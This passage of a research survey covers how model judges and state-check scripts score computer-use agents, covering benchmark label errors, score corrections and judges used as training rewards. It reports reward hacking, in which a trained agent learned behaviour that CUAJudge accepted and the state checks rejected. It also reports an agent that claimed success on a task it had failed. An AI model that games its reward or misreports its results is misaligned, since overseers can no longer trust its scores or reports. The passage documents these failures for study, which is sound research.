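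The annotators also labelled 346 important actions, 182 good and 164 bad. The definition uses the change in the chance of success,

Δ = P(success after the action) − P(success before it).

A key bad action greatly lowers this chance and is one that an agent would be likely to choose. The definition therefore favours mistakes that look reasonable, the kind a judge might miss. Annotators have to estimate both properties because a single recording does not show the probabilities.

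The team got its best results by combining several prompts and requiring a unanimous vote. With this method, 89.8% of the accepted runs had succeeded and 93.3% of the rejected ones had failed. For actions, the figures were 81.7% and 85.1%. If the method gives no verdict when the votes differ, part of its accuracy comes from skipping difficult cases. The team also analysed 53 errors by judges and attributed about 19 to faulty reasoning and 16 to misreading the screen.

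The high scores for actions are consistent with the low step scores on CUAStepBench, because the two benchmarks have different proportions of correct and wrong items. Suppose a judge catches 80% of wrong steps and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. On the *CUARewardBench* actions, 88% of its flags would be right. On CUAStepBench, where only 9% of steps are wrong, 44% would be right.

Human labels can still be wrong. Rosset and colleagues reread 30 runs that AgentRewardBench marks as successes and rejected 8 of them under their own guidelines. If the 30 were a random sample, they would probably reject between 14% and 44% of all the runs marked as successes. A judge that also rejected the disputed runs would appear to make many false negatives, even though Rosset and colleagues would agree with it.

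Their guidelines may be stricter than the original experts', so some of the eight labels may not be mistakes. The review also covered only runs the experts had marked as successes, so it could not find correct runs marked as failures.

### Real runs labelled by state checks

In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built OmniGUIRewardBench without new human labelling. They collected runs from five benchmarks for Android, Ubuntu, Windows, macOS and the web, and labelled each run using its benchmark's own checking rules. The agents ranged from small open models to Claude Sonnet 4.5. About half of the 1,409 runs succeeded.

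Across eight models, average accuracy was 62.8% for an older judge called DigiRL, 73.9% for ZeroGUI and 81.6% for OS-Themis. DigiRL checks one screen after another until it finds one that meets the goal. With GPT-5-mini, it found no such screen in any run, so it rejected every run and still had an accuracy of 50.3%. On the macOS runs, the same verdicts gave 79.2%, because about four in five of those runs had failed. The whole collection is balanced between successes and failures, but not every platform is, so accuracy figures from different platforms are not directly comparable.

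The labels are also wrong wherever the state checks are wrong. Wan and colleagues had Codex judge runs from the collection, and its verdict differed from the label in 71 of them. A person reviewed those 71 without knowing which verdict came from Codex, and agreed with Codex on 48. The reviewer therefore disputed 3.4% of the labels if Codex judged the whole collection, as the paper says in one place, or about 5% if it judged about 1,000 runs, as the paper says in another.

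The true share could be higher, because no one reviewed the runs on which Codex and the check made the same mistake. It could also be lower if the reviewer missed something only the check could detect, such as a setting that never appeared on the screen. An error rate of a few percent matters little when a judge has an accuracy of 65%, but it matters more when researchers compare judges that score above 90% or when the wrong labels are concentrated among the near misses.

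### Comparing the methods

The table summarises the trade-offs, including those of swapped pairs.

| Method | Realism | Certainty of labels | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped pairs | Real screens, but human work without agent errors | High for failures, lower for successes | About seven hours per recording | Errors that annotators thought of |
| Filtering by a judge's confidence | Depends on the pool of runs | Low where the recording lacks evidence | Judging the pool, then labelling every step | Leaves out the filtering judge's confident mistakes |
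| Inserted errors | Real screens, but later steps do not show the consequences | Moderate, since an altered action may still be valid | Low, even for thousands of examples | Errors that are easy to describe or automate |
| Real runs with human labels | High | Moderate, since reviewers overlook details and apply different standards | Expert time for every run | Many obvious failures, unless researchers select for near misses |
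| Real runs with state-check labels | High | High if the check matches the instruction | Low once the checks exist | Tasks that a program can check |

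## Checking application state instead of pictures

A state check reads what an application has stored, so it can answer questions that a screenshot can't. It can also be wrong, for example by rejecting correct work that its writer did not anticipate. Some newer judges combine the two approaches by inspecting the computer itself after the run.

### Three tagged photos

In one task from OpenComputer, a benchmark by Wei and colleagues, the agent must import three images into the photo program darktable, create the tag "batch_processed", attach it to all three, and rate them one, three and five stars. Kimi K2.6 took 53 steps, and a model judge found that the run met all ten requirements. Some of the judge's evidence for the tag was indirect: the agent had selected all three images when it created the tag. The tag was therefore probably attached to all three, but a program can apply a change to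 only one of several selected items.

Darktable stores its list of tags in one database and a table that pairs images with tags in another. For each image, the check looks up the paired tags and searches for the name "batch_processed". If the image has the tag, the query returns a row with the tag's number and name, and the requirement passes. Otherwise it returns nothing.

The first version of this check looked for the list of tags in library.db, but the installed version of darktable keeps it in data.db. The check counted the resulting query error as a failure, and the run passed only 6 of 10 requirements. After the query was corrected, the same saved state passed all 10. A missing table does not show that a tag is missing, so a safer check would report errors separately from failed requirements.

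### How the checks are made and repaired

A coding agent writes one checking program for each of OpenComputer's 33 applications. It first lists what it can inspect and how. For example, it can inspect open web pages through the browser's debugging interface, documents through LibreOffice's programming interface, and settings through the application's database. It then writes an average of 17.7 commands per application that return this information in a structured form. It tests the commands on the real software with correct and incorrect examples, missing files and closed applications, and fixes any that fail.

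These commands can reveal differences that don't show on the screen. In one spreadsheet task, the user wants commission rates calculated with a formula. A cell that displays 8% may contain the formula or just a typed number, so the checks test both the formula and its result.

To find remaining errors, Wei and colleagues have a strong agent carry out about 15 fairly easy tasks per application. A model judge assesses each requirement, and the state checks run on the same final state. When the two disagree, the system determines which was wrong. It may then change the checks and their documentation, but not the run, the task or the expected result. The two disagreed in 159 of 450 such runs. The system traced 76 of these cases to faulty checks and repaired 68 of those within three attempts.

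This procedure finds an error in a check only when the check and the judge disagree, so it misses a check that is too loose if the judge also wrongly accepts the run. The tasks are easy enough that the agent should usually succeed, so the runs probably reveal more checks that are too strict than too loose.

The benchmark may also produce false positives because its software tries to save the open file before the checks run, in applications where saving matters. This protects an agent from losing its work, but it could hide the agent's failure to save, which was the mistake in the mirrored GIMP image described earlier.

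### State checks and a judge compared with people

Wei and colleagues compared the state checks and the model judge with human verdicts on 120 completed runs. The judge used the same list of requirements as the state checks and could request more screenshots.

| | State checks before repair | State checks after repair | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on the run that matched people | 85.2% | 94.1% (113 of 120) | 79.2% (95 of 120) |
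| Verdicts on single requirements that matched people | – | 97.3% | 92.2% |

The repaired checks agreed with people on 18 more runs than the judge did, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Before the repairs, they led by only about seven runs, so most of the advantage came from corrections that a model judge had helped to identify.

The choice of tasks also favours state checks in this comparison. OpenComputer includes only tasks whose requirements a program can test, so tasks that need visual judgement could not count against the checks. The published figures don't show how many of the seven remaining errors were false positives.

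### Correct runs that scripts reject

Evidence against state checks comes from *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model labelled every run. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure.

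| Benchmark | What its scripts examine | Runs reviewed | Correct runs rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Files and application state | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Database records | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | Match with a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
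| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The scripts rejected correct work in 16 runs (10.7%), and the task was broken in seven (4.7%). In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the script rejected its answer. In a broken OSWorld task, the agent was supposed to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

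WebArena's five errors came from matching the text of an answer, not from checking state. OSWorld and WorkArena, which check stored state, together rejected 8 correct runs out of 81, or about 10%. WorkArena had no such errors, but with only 24 runs, its true rate could be as high as 14%.

The exact percentages also depend on who reviews the runs. On the 104 runs everyone labelled, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one human group. These runs were harder than average because they included every disagreement between the models.

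Screenshots helped GPT-5.5 and Claude find errors in the scripts. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 identified 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and Claude identified 6 instead of 10.

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. The benchmark's scripts accepted 55.9% of the runs, or about 202. The researchers reviewed all the accepted runs and found no false positives. Two annotators then reviewed the rejected runs. One found 37 false negatives and the other found 35. They agreed on 34, which is about 21% of the rejections. In the smaller OSWorld sample by Dong and colleagues, 14% of the rejections (8 of 57) were wrong.

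Cui and colleagues give three typical causes:

- The script expected one particular method. An agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with shell commands instead of the settings page, and the script rejected the result.
- The script listed too few acceptable answers. An agent had to name a photo after the mountain it showed and chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only variants such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".
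- The instruction was ambiguous. The user wanted a new column in a table that occupied columns A and B. The agent used column D, but the script looked only in column C.

The last case is debatable, because most people would probably expect the new column to be next to the others.

### Scripts that accept too much

The reviewers found no false positives in about 200 accepted runs. This suggests that false positives are rare on OSWorld, but the result is also consistent with a rate of nearly 2%. The reviewers could also have missed errors that did not appear in the recordings.

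Other scripts have been less accurate. In AgentRewardBench, experts judged that about 16% of the runs that passed the benchmarks' rule-based checks had failed. In *Veritas* (2026), a language model read the scripts for 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, and looked for results that the scripts would score wrongly. For 27 tasks, the model produced a wrong result that the script accepted or a correct one that the script rejected. A second model tried to refute the audit's findings. Of the 158 findings it could not refute, 91 were flaws that made a script too lenient and 29 were flaws that made one too strict.

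One script in that audit scored a list of genes but did not penalize wrong entries. Another never tested a result that the task explicitly required. A script could also be too strict, as when one gave zero points for standard commands of Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on computing clusters.

These findings do not contradict the OSWorld audit, because a loophole can exist without an agent happening to use it. *Veritas* deliberately constructs results to expose weaknesses, whereas Cui and colleagues examined what one agent had done.

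### Why the findings are compatible

Suppose 60 of 100 runs succeed. A state check accepts 52 of the successes and none of the failures. A judge accepts 56 of the successes but also 14 of the failures. The check is right about 92 runs and the judge about 82. But someone who reviews only the 48 runs the check rejected will find that 8 of them, or 17%, succeeded. A state check can therefore be more accurate than a judge overall, as in OpenComputer, and still reject a substantial number of correct runs, as in OSWorld.

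The two methods also tend to fail on different tasks. State checks are less reliable when a task allows several methods or answers, and they repeat the same mistake whenever an agent chooses the same unexpected solution. Judges are less reliable when the evidence is tiny, visible only briefly or absent from the screen. A run is therefore worth reviewing when the two disagree.

Whether a judge or state checks are more accurate depends on the particular judge and checks. In the review by Wan and colleagues described earlier, a person examined 71 disagreements between Codex and OmniGUIRewardBench's rule-based labels, and sided with Codex on 48 and with the rules on 23. The two were equally accurate on runs where they agreed, so by this reviewer's standard, Codex was right on 25 more runs than the rules, or roughly 2% of the collection. In OpenComputer, the state checks were right on 18 more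 of the 120 runs than the judge, or 15%. OpenComputer's checks had gone through several rounds of repair, and Codex is one of the stronger judges.

### A judge that starts with the recording

A judge with access to the computer can look for evidence that is missing from the recording, and nobody has to write a script for each task. VAGEN, the judge by Cui and colleagues, starts with the evidence that is easiest to gather.

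A model first summarizes the agent's record. It keeps what the agent saw and did but leaves out its plans and reasoning, which may contain mistaken claims. VAGEN then works in up to three stages:

1. It considers the summary and the last screenshot, and gives a verdict if the evidence is clear.
2. If not, it opens earlier screenshots that the summary suggests are relevant.
3. If those are not enough, it inspects the computer with shell commands or Python code, or by operating the interface.

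In one run, a user wanted to turn on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. The agent opened the right menu and clicked, but the menu closed, and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent reported success. VAGEN found no proof in the earlier screenshots that the mode was on. It then noticed a notification on the current screen, opened the menu itself and found the switch still off. VAGEN confirmed this with shell commands and rejected the run.

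The table compares the verdicts of VAGEN and other judges with the human labels on the 361 OSWorld-Verified runs. All the judges used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The false positive rates and the last row are calculated from about 236 successes, which are the 202 the scripts accepted plus the 34 the annotators added.

| Judge | Evidence | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | False positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
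| DigiRL | Last screenshot | 85.7% | 72.8% | 73.8% | 23% |
| ZeroGUI | Last 15 screenshots | 87.1% | 88.2% | 83.7% | 25% |
| ProRe | Run and live computer | 90.0% | 90.8% | 87.3% | 19% |
| VAGEN | Run and live computer | 94.0% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 11% |
| OSWorld's scripts | Stored state | 100% | 86% | 91% | 0% |

VAGEN and the scripts had similar accuracy but made different kinds of errors. The scripts rejected 34 successful runs and accepted no failed ones, while VAGEN rejected about 11 successful runs and accepted about 14 failed ones. The comparison may slightly favor the scripts, because their verdict stood whenever the two annotators disagreed.

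Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the agent and the judge in this test, but VAGEN did equally well on runs by a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, where its accuracy was 93.4% and ProRe's was 88.4%. When Cui and colleagues used the scripts' verdicts as labels instead of the human ones, VAGEN's measured accuracy on the Claude runs was only 83.1%. Uncorrected scripts can therefore make a good judge look considerably worse than it is.

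To measure what access to the computer adds, the researchers removed the tools for inspecting it. Accuracy, measured against the scripts, fell from 83.1% to 78.5%. It fell to 79.4% when they removed only the ability to operate the interface, and to 82.0% when they removed only shell commands and Python.

VAGEN averaged 17.4 steps, 11.9 screenshots and 1,218 output tokens per run. ZeroGUI used more screenshots (14.1) but fewer output tokens (832), and it did not interact with the computer. VAGEN's steps take time, and the virtual machine has to stay available after the agent has finished.

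### A judge that starts with conditions

The Interactive Reward Agent by Shi and colleagues, whose mistakes on Chrome, VLC and GIMP tasks appeared earlier, uses a different procedure. It receives the instruction and the first and last screenshots, and lists the conditions that should hold if the task succeeded. It then checks each condition on the live computer and can try another source if the first is inconclusive. If there are N conditions and yᵢ is 1 when condition i holds and 0 when it does not, the score is

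r = (1/N) Σ yᵢ.

A score above 0.8 counts as success. With five or fewer conditions, one violation rejects the run. With six, a run that violates one condition scores 5/6 ≈ 0.83 and passes. A judge that follows this rule will accept some near misses even when it correctly identifies the error.

In one of the successful examples, a user wanted Chrome to stop opening the website funbrain.com at startup. The first and last screenshots looked the same, and a judge given only those two scored the run 0.10. The Interactive Reward Agent searched Chrome's preferences, its policy folders and the desktop shortcuts for the address. The agent didn't find it and accepted the run, as did the benchmark's script.

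The table compares this procedure with a single verdict from the same two screenshots.

| Model | Accuracy, screenshots only | Accuracy, Interactive Reward Agent | Tokens, screenshots only | Tokens, Interactive Reward Agent (median) | Tokens, Interactive Reward Agent (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | 86.9% | 3,050 | 14,900 | 59,500 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 85.4% | 3,110 | 23,800 | 120,000 |
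| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 78.8% | 85.0% | 2,980 | 25,900 | 139,100 |

Accuracy rose by 6.2 to 9.1 percentage points. With GPT-5.5, a typical run needed about five times as many tokens, but the average was almost 20 times as high because some runs used far more. The gain doesn't isolate the effect of live access, because the judge used for comparison saw only two screenshots and might have done better with the whole recording.

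With GPT-5.5, the Interactive Reward Agent accepted 8 of 169 failed runs and rejected 34 of 152 successful ones. It also erred toward rejection on 100 newly generated tasks that people had labelled, accepting none of the 71 failures but rejecting 6 of the 29 successes. This is probably partly because the judge is prompted to treat any condition it cannot verify as not met.

Inspecting the computer can also change it. Shi and colleagues ran the benchmark's scripts after each judge had finished and used the results as labels. The scripts counted 171 successes for the judges that only looked at screenshots, but 152 after the Interactive Reward Agent, using GPT-5.5, had inspected the computer. Some of the difference may come from replaying the agents' actions, which does not always produce the same state. The judge may also have undone some correct work while examining it. Cui and colleagues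 recommend giving judges read-only access wherever possible and running them on isolated machines.

### When the judge stops too early

Tools help only if the judge uses them. In the full-screen VLC run, the Interactive Reward Agent decided from the screenshots alone. Its prompt may have encouraged this. It recommends using the attached screenshots to check anything visible, which full-screen mode seems to be, and more direct checks only for hidden settings.

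VAGEN can make the same mistake in its first stage. In the invented expense run, the last screenshot shows 12 expenses and the correct total. If the summary says only that the agent selected a project for each receipt, VAGEN might classify the evidence as clear and never look for Harbour West.

More exploration is not always better, however. Shi and colleagues tested a version that could operate the interface but had no list of conditions or other tools. With Qwen3.6, it rejected many more successful runs than the judge that saw only two screenshots, apparently because it treated failed searches as evidence that the agent had failed.

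*VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge to decide what to check and when to stop. The paper argues that larger models and worked examples help little with this, because a judge learns whether a check is useful only by trying it. It reports that the trained judge, with about one billion parameters, outperformed much larger models that had only been given instructions.

### What a state check cannot settle

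Some requirements have no stored value that a program could check. A script can confirm that a poster has the right dimensions and contains the requested text, but not whether the layout is attractive or suits the occasion. The same applies to some geometric requirements, such as those involving the Draw.io arrows that Wei and colleagues left out of OpenComputer. For such tasks, they suggest combining state checks with a visual judgement of the remaining requirements.

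In other cases, the state exists but the tester cannot read it. When an agent buys a book from a live online shop, the order is stored on the company's server. A judge can open the order page but must rely on what it shows. Phones are also less accessible than desktop computers. For AndroidWorld, a set of smartphone tasks, Cui and colleagues had to remove VAGEN's shell and Python tools, so VAGEN could check the result only by operating the phone as the agent had. Its accuracy on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still 93.1%, compared with 87.9% for a judge that received the actions and screenshots.

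The final state may also not show how the agent reached it. If a user asks the agent to design a part with a particular tool, a check of the finished file may accept a part made with a different tool. Dong and colleagues argue that a check should test exactly what the instruction states, including any restriction on the method, which may require a record of the agent's actions.

Even when all the relevant state is available, a check tests only what its writer included. In one OpenComputer task, the agent must arrange a short piano piece for four instruments, with staccato marks on four cello notes and nowhere else. A check that the score contains exactly four staccato marks would catch an extra one. Another check requires at least 52 notes, the correct total, but a cello part with one wrong pitch would still pass. The published example checks for this task don't test individual pitches, although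 the full set may.

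## What judge errors do to benchmark scores and training

A benchmark usually reports the share of runs that its judge or state check accepted. When the evaluator makes mistakes, that share differs from the agent's true success rate, and the size of the difference depends on how good the agent is. Training on the verdicts can make the difference larger, because the agent learns to produce whatever the judge accepts.

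### From the true rate to the reported rate

Suppose an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs. With FNR and FPR for the judge's false negative and false positive rates, the judge accepts a successful run with probability 1 − FNR and a failed run with probability FPR. The reported success rate q is therefore

q = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR.

If both error rates are known, solving for p gives the true rate:

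p = (q − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends applying it to scores from model judges and estimating the judges' error rates from a human-labelled calibration set.

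WebJudge with o4-mini accepted 22% of the failed runs and rejected 33% of the successful ones on the internal test set of Rosset and colleagues. The table applies these rates to three hypothetical agents.

| True success rate | Reported success rate | Successes among accepted runs | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.5% | 25% | 23% |
| 40% | 40.0% | 67% | 26% |
| 80% | 58.0% | 92% | 31% |

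The judge makes the weak agent look much better than it is and the strong agent much worse. The middle agent's score is exactly right, but only because the judge's errors cancel out. In 1,000 runs, this agent succeeds 400 times. The judge rejects 132 of the successes and accepts 132 of the 600 failures, so it also counts 400 successes. Comparing only these totals would not reveal that 264 of its verdicts are wrong.

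Judge errors also shrink the measured differences between agents. The reported rate rises by only 1 − FPR − FNR = 0.45 points for each point of real improvement, so an agent that improves from 40% to 50% appears to improve from 40% to 44.5%. If the error rates are the same for every agent, the ranking doesn't change.

The correction restores the differences but also magnifies the noise. On a benchmark of 300 tasks, a reported rate of 40% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Dividing by 0.45 raises this to 6.3 points, before counting any uncertainty in the error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. When it is zero, the judge accepts successes and failures equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about p. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore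 requires the judge to accept successes more often than failures.

### When the error rates change

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new runs as on the calibration runs. These rates can differ even when the same agent produces both sets of runs, as in Rosset and colleagues' two test sets, which use different tasks. On the second set, WebJudge with o4-mini had a false positive rate of 0.40 and a false negative rate of 0.12. Correcting a hypothetical benchmark success rate of 45% would give 51% with the error rates from the first set, but 10% with those from the second.

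The false positive rate may also rise as agents improve, though this is inferred, not measured. A judge accepts near misses more often than crashes or abandoned runs, and a better agent crashes less, so near misses may make up a larger share of its remaining failures. A rate measured on a weaker agent's runs would then be too low for the stronger one.

The hypothetical judge from the first section accepted 95% of successes, 80% of near misses and no obvious failures. Its false positive rate was 20%, because a quarter of that agent's failures were near misses. Suppose a second agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, and 15 of its 20 failures are near misses. The judge accepts 76 successes and 12 near misses, or 88 runs. Correcting this with the old rates gives

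(0.88 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) ≈ 91%,

which is further from the true 80% than the uncorrected score. The judge's false positive rate on the second agent's runs is 60%, and with that figure the correction would give the right answer.

Some of the premises have support. AgentHorizon's results show that a judge's accuracy can drop sharply on harder near misses. In OpenComputer, GPT-5.4's failed runs got much further than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, although the two agents had similar success rates. So the mix of failures can vary between agents, though this comparison does not show that it changes with skill. By the same argument, a judge that agrees closely with people on runs by agents that mostly fail, as in WindowsWorld, may do worse on a stronger agent's runs.

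### Benchmark scores recomputed by another judge

Rosset and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They used their Universal Verifier to judge runs by Fara-7B and GPT-5 on three web benchmarks, then compared its verdicts with those of each benchmark's own judge. The false positive rates in the table are calculated as if the Universal Verifier were always correct. The last column, calculated for this report, adjusts the Universal Verifier's scores for the errors it was measured to make on Fara-7B's runs from the same benchmark.

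| Benchmark and agent | Runs | Benchmark's own judge | Universal Verifier | Own judge's false positive rate | Universal Verifier, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 594 | 74.6% | 37.9% | 60% | – |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 593 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 72% | – |
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 298 | 32.2% | 15.8% | 23% | 13% |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 276 | 62.0% | 48.6% | 49% | 67% |
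| WebTailBench, Fara-7B | 599 | 39.6% | 23.2% | 25% | 33% |
| WebTailBench, GPT-5 | 597 | 62.5% | 39.9% | 49% | 58% |

All six scores fall by 13 to 37 points. GPT-5 stays ahead on every benchmark, but its lead grows from 16 to 33 points on WebVoyager and shrinks from 23 to 17 on WebTailBench.

However, the Universal Verifier also makes errors, and it rejected about three in ten successful runs in the human-labelled sets. Correcting for this raises three of the four scores that can be corrected. For GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web, the corrected score is higher than the original score. These corrections are rough because they apply error rates from Fara-7B's runs to GPT-5, and the Online-Mind2Web rates depend on only 17 successful runs.

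WebVoyager has no human-labelled set. Correcting GPT-5's 71.0% with the error rates from either of the other two benchmarks' labelled sets would give a true success rate above 100%. Sampling error could explain a small excess, but even a true rate just below 100% is implausible on live websites. The Universal Verifier therefore probably rejected a smaller share of successes on these runs than on the labelled ones, which is another sign that error rates do not transfer well.

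On all three benchmarks, the benchmark's own judge had a higher false positive rate for GPT-5 than for Fara-7B. The better agent's failures may be harder to detect, but errors by the Universal Verifier could also explain the difference, because these rates treat its verdicts as correct. Its measured error rates imply that about 5% of the Fara-7B runs it rejected on Online-Mind2Web were really successes, compared with about 40% of the GPT-5 runs. WebJudge, this benchmark's own judge, accepted 88% of the successes in the human-labelled set, and accepting a success that the Universal Verifier rejected counts as a false positive. Even if WebJudge accepted true failures equally often for both agents, and the two judges' errors were unrelated, its apparent false positive rate would rise from 23% for Fara-7B to about 47% for GPT-5.

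Most of the increase to 49% may therefore come from the reference. To settle the question, people would have to label runs by a weak and a strong agent on the same tasks.

### Selecting runs concentrates the errors

Developers also use judges to choose among runs, and then the share of accepted runs that actually failed matters more than the judge's overall accuracy. Suppose an agent makes ten runs at each task and succeeds in 10% of them, and WebJudge selects one run that it accepts. With the error rates from the first table, and if all runs and errors are independent, WebJudge accepts at least one run in 95% of the tasks, but only about 25% of the selected runs are real successes. Selection more than doubles the agent's success rate, but a score based on WebJudge's verdicts would be 95%.

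The agent can't complete some tasks, so all ten attempts fail and any run the judge accepts is a false positive. But a judge that correctly rejects one attempt at a task may recognize the same mistake in the others, which would make the reported figure less inflated. A judge that ranks runs by a continuous score has a similar problem, because a run can score high either because it is good or because the judge overestimated it.

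Using the judge to filter training data has the same selection effect. In the example from the first section, the judge accepted 57 successes and 8 failures, and all eight failures were near misses. The accepted runs would therefore contain no crashes, but about one in eight would teach an agent to finish a task with a small error.

Filtering training runs with a judge can still be much better than not filtering them. Li and colleagues, who built the judge OS-Themis, collected 15,110 Android runs and trained two Qwen3-VL models on the runs that OS-Themis accepted. On AndroidWorld, the 4B model improved by 6.9 points and the 8B model by 5.0. Both models gained less from runs filtered by the older judges DigiRL and ZeroGUI, and training on all the runs made both worse.

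### The judge as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks during training and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. If the reward is 1 for an accepted run and 0 for a rejected one, the average reward is simply q, the reported success rate. Li and colleagues derive the consequence for a simplified case with one good and one bad kind of run. The expected update is proportional to

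1 − FNR − FPR,

the same quantity that appears in the denominator of the correction. In this model, an imperfect judge slows learning but does not change its direction, as long as it accepts good runs more often than bad ones. Li and colleagues conclude that a developer should give up some recall if this reduces the false positive rate by more.

One part of OS-Themis audits the evidence before the verdict. Adding it lowered recall from 88.4% to 82.3% and raised precision from 85.7% to 92.8%. These changes mean that the false positive rate on the test set fell from about 15% to 6%, and recall minus the false positive rate (1 − FNR − FPR) rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76.

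The result is less reassuring when there are two kinds of failure. The hypothetical judge gives an average reward of 0.95 for a success, 0.80 for a near miss and 0 for an obvious failure. An agent that turns 10% of its runs from obvious failures into near misses gains 0.08 in average reward. Turning those near misses into successes adds only another 0.015, so training rewards finishing the task much more than getting the last detail right.

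### SeekJudge compared with state checks

Wan and colleagues tested whether a model judge can replace state checks in reinforcement learning. They trained two agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on three parts of OSWorld: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress, and operating-system tasks. For each agent and domain, they did a separate training run with each of four rewards: OSWorld's own state checks, CUAJudge, OS-Themis and SeekJudge.

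In each of 75 training steps, the agent made eight attempts at each of eight tasks. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight.

Every 15 steps, Wan and colleagues tested the agent three times on separate tasks and scored the results with OSWorld's state checks. The table gives the mean success rate across all these tests and the three domains.

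| Reward during training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| State checks | 22.9% | 30.2% | 26.5% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% | 24.8% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% | 24.1% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% | 29.8% |

SeekJudge beat the state checks by 3.3 points on average, even though the state checks also did the final scoring. Wan and colleagues give a standard error of 1.15 points. They base it on three pairs of repeated training runs, whose results had a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. For a difference between two rewards, averaged over six combinations of agent and domain, this gives

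2.0 × √2 / √6 ≈ 1.15.

The gap is thus 2.9 standard errors, but that standard error covers only the variation between repeated training runs on the same tasks. Each domain had only 12 to 24 training tasks and 12 to 23 test tasks, and the gap ranged from +8.4 points for UI-TARS on Impress to −2.5 points for Qwen on operating-system tasks. The standard error estimated from this spread is about 1.6 points. The result is good evidence that SeekJudge can match state checks in this setting, but weaker evidence that it is better.

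The rewards differed in form as well as accuracy. SeekJudge gave a continuous score plus points for individual steps, while the other three gave only a pass or a fail. If all eight attempts at a task fail, a pass-or-fail reward is the same for each and the agent learns nothing from that task, but a graded reward can still favour the better attempts. When Wan and colleagues reduced SeekJudge to pass or fail for UI-TARS on Impress, test success fell from 38.8% to 35.9%. That was still above the 30.4% achieved with state checks, so the graded score does not explain the whole gap in this case.

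SeekJudge's score comes from a small statistical model that Wan and colleagues fitted on about 1,000 runs by the untrained agents. OSWorld's state checks, which SeekJudge was meant to replace, supplied the labels. In the same Impress setting, a version fitted on other data reached 36.5%, so SeekJudge's advantage there did not depend on those labels.

SeekJudge could succeed in training even though it accepted many failed runs on CUAStepBench, because GRPO uses only the score differences between attempts at the same task. If a judge scores all eight attempts too high by the same amount, the excess cancels out, so the judge only needs to rank them correctly.

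### Reward gains that the state checks did not confirm

During the training of Qwen3-VL-8B, OSWorld's state checks also scored every run, whichever reward the agent was learning from. The table shows how the pass rates under the reward and the state checks changed over the 75 steps, averaged over the three domains. The last two columns give the reward's pass rate minus that of the state checks.

| Reward during training | Change in pass rate under the reward | Change under the state checks | Difference at start | Difference at end |
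|---|---|---|---|---|
| State checks | +16.0 | +16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | +30.1 | +5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge accepted fewer runs than the state checks at first, but many more by the end. Its error rates must have changed during training. If they had stayed constant, its pass rate would have risen by only 1 − FPR − FNR points for each point of real improvement. The 5.1-point improvement under the state checks could then have raised CUAJudge's pass rate by at most 5.1 points, but the rate rose by 30.1.

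CUAJudge's error rates, measured against the state checks, must therefore have changed considerably during training. The agent evidently learned behaviour that CUAJudge accepts and the checks reject, which researchers call reward hacking. The checks may have wrongly rejected some correct solutions, but that would hardly explain a 25-point shift. The pass rates alone don't show whether the agent produced more near misses or found some other weakness in the judge.

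This is stronger evidence of shifting error rates than the comparison between Fara-7B and GPT-5, because the reference was not a model. But the agent was trained on the judge's verdicts, and one that improved in some other way would have less opportunity to learn the judge's weaknesses. For OS-Themis, the unconfirmed part of the gain was only 2.9 points, which may be noise.

### A judge for every subgoal

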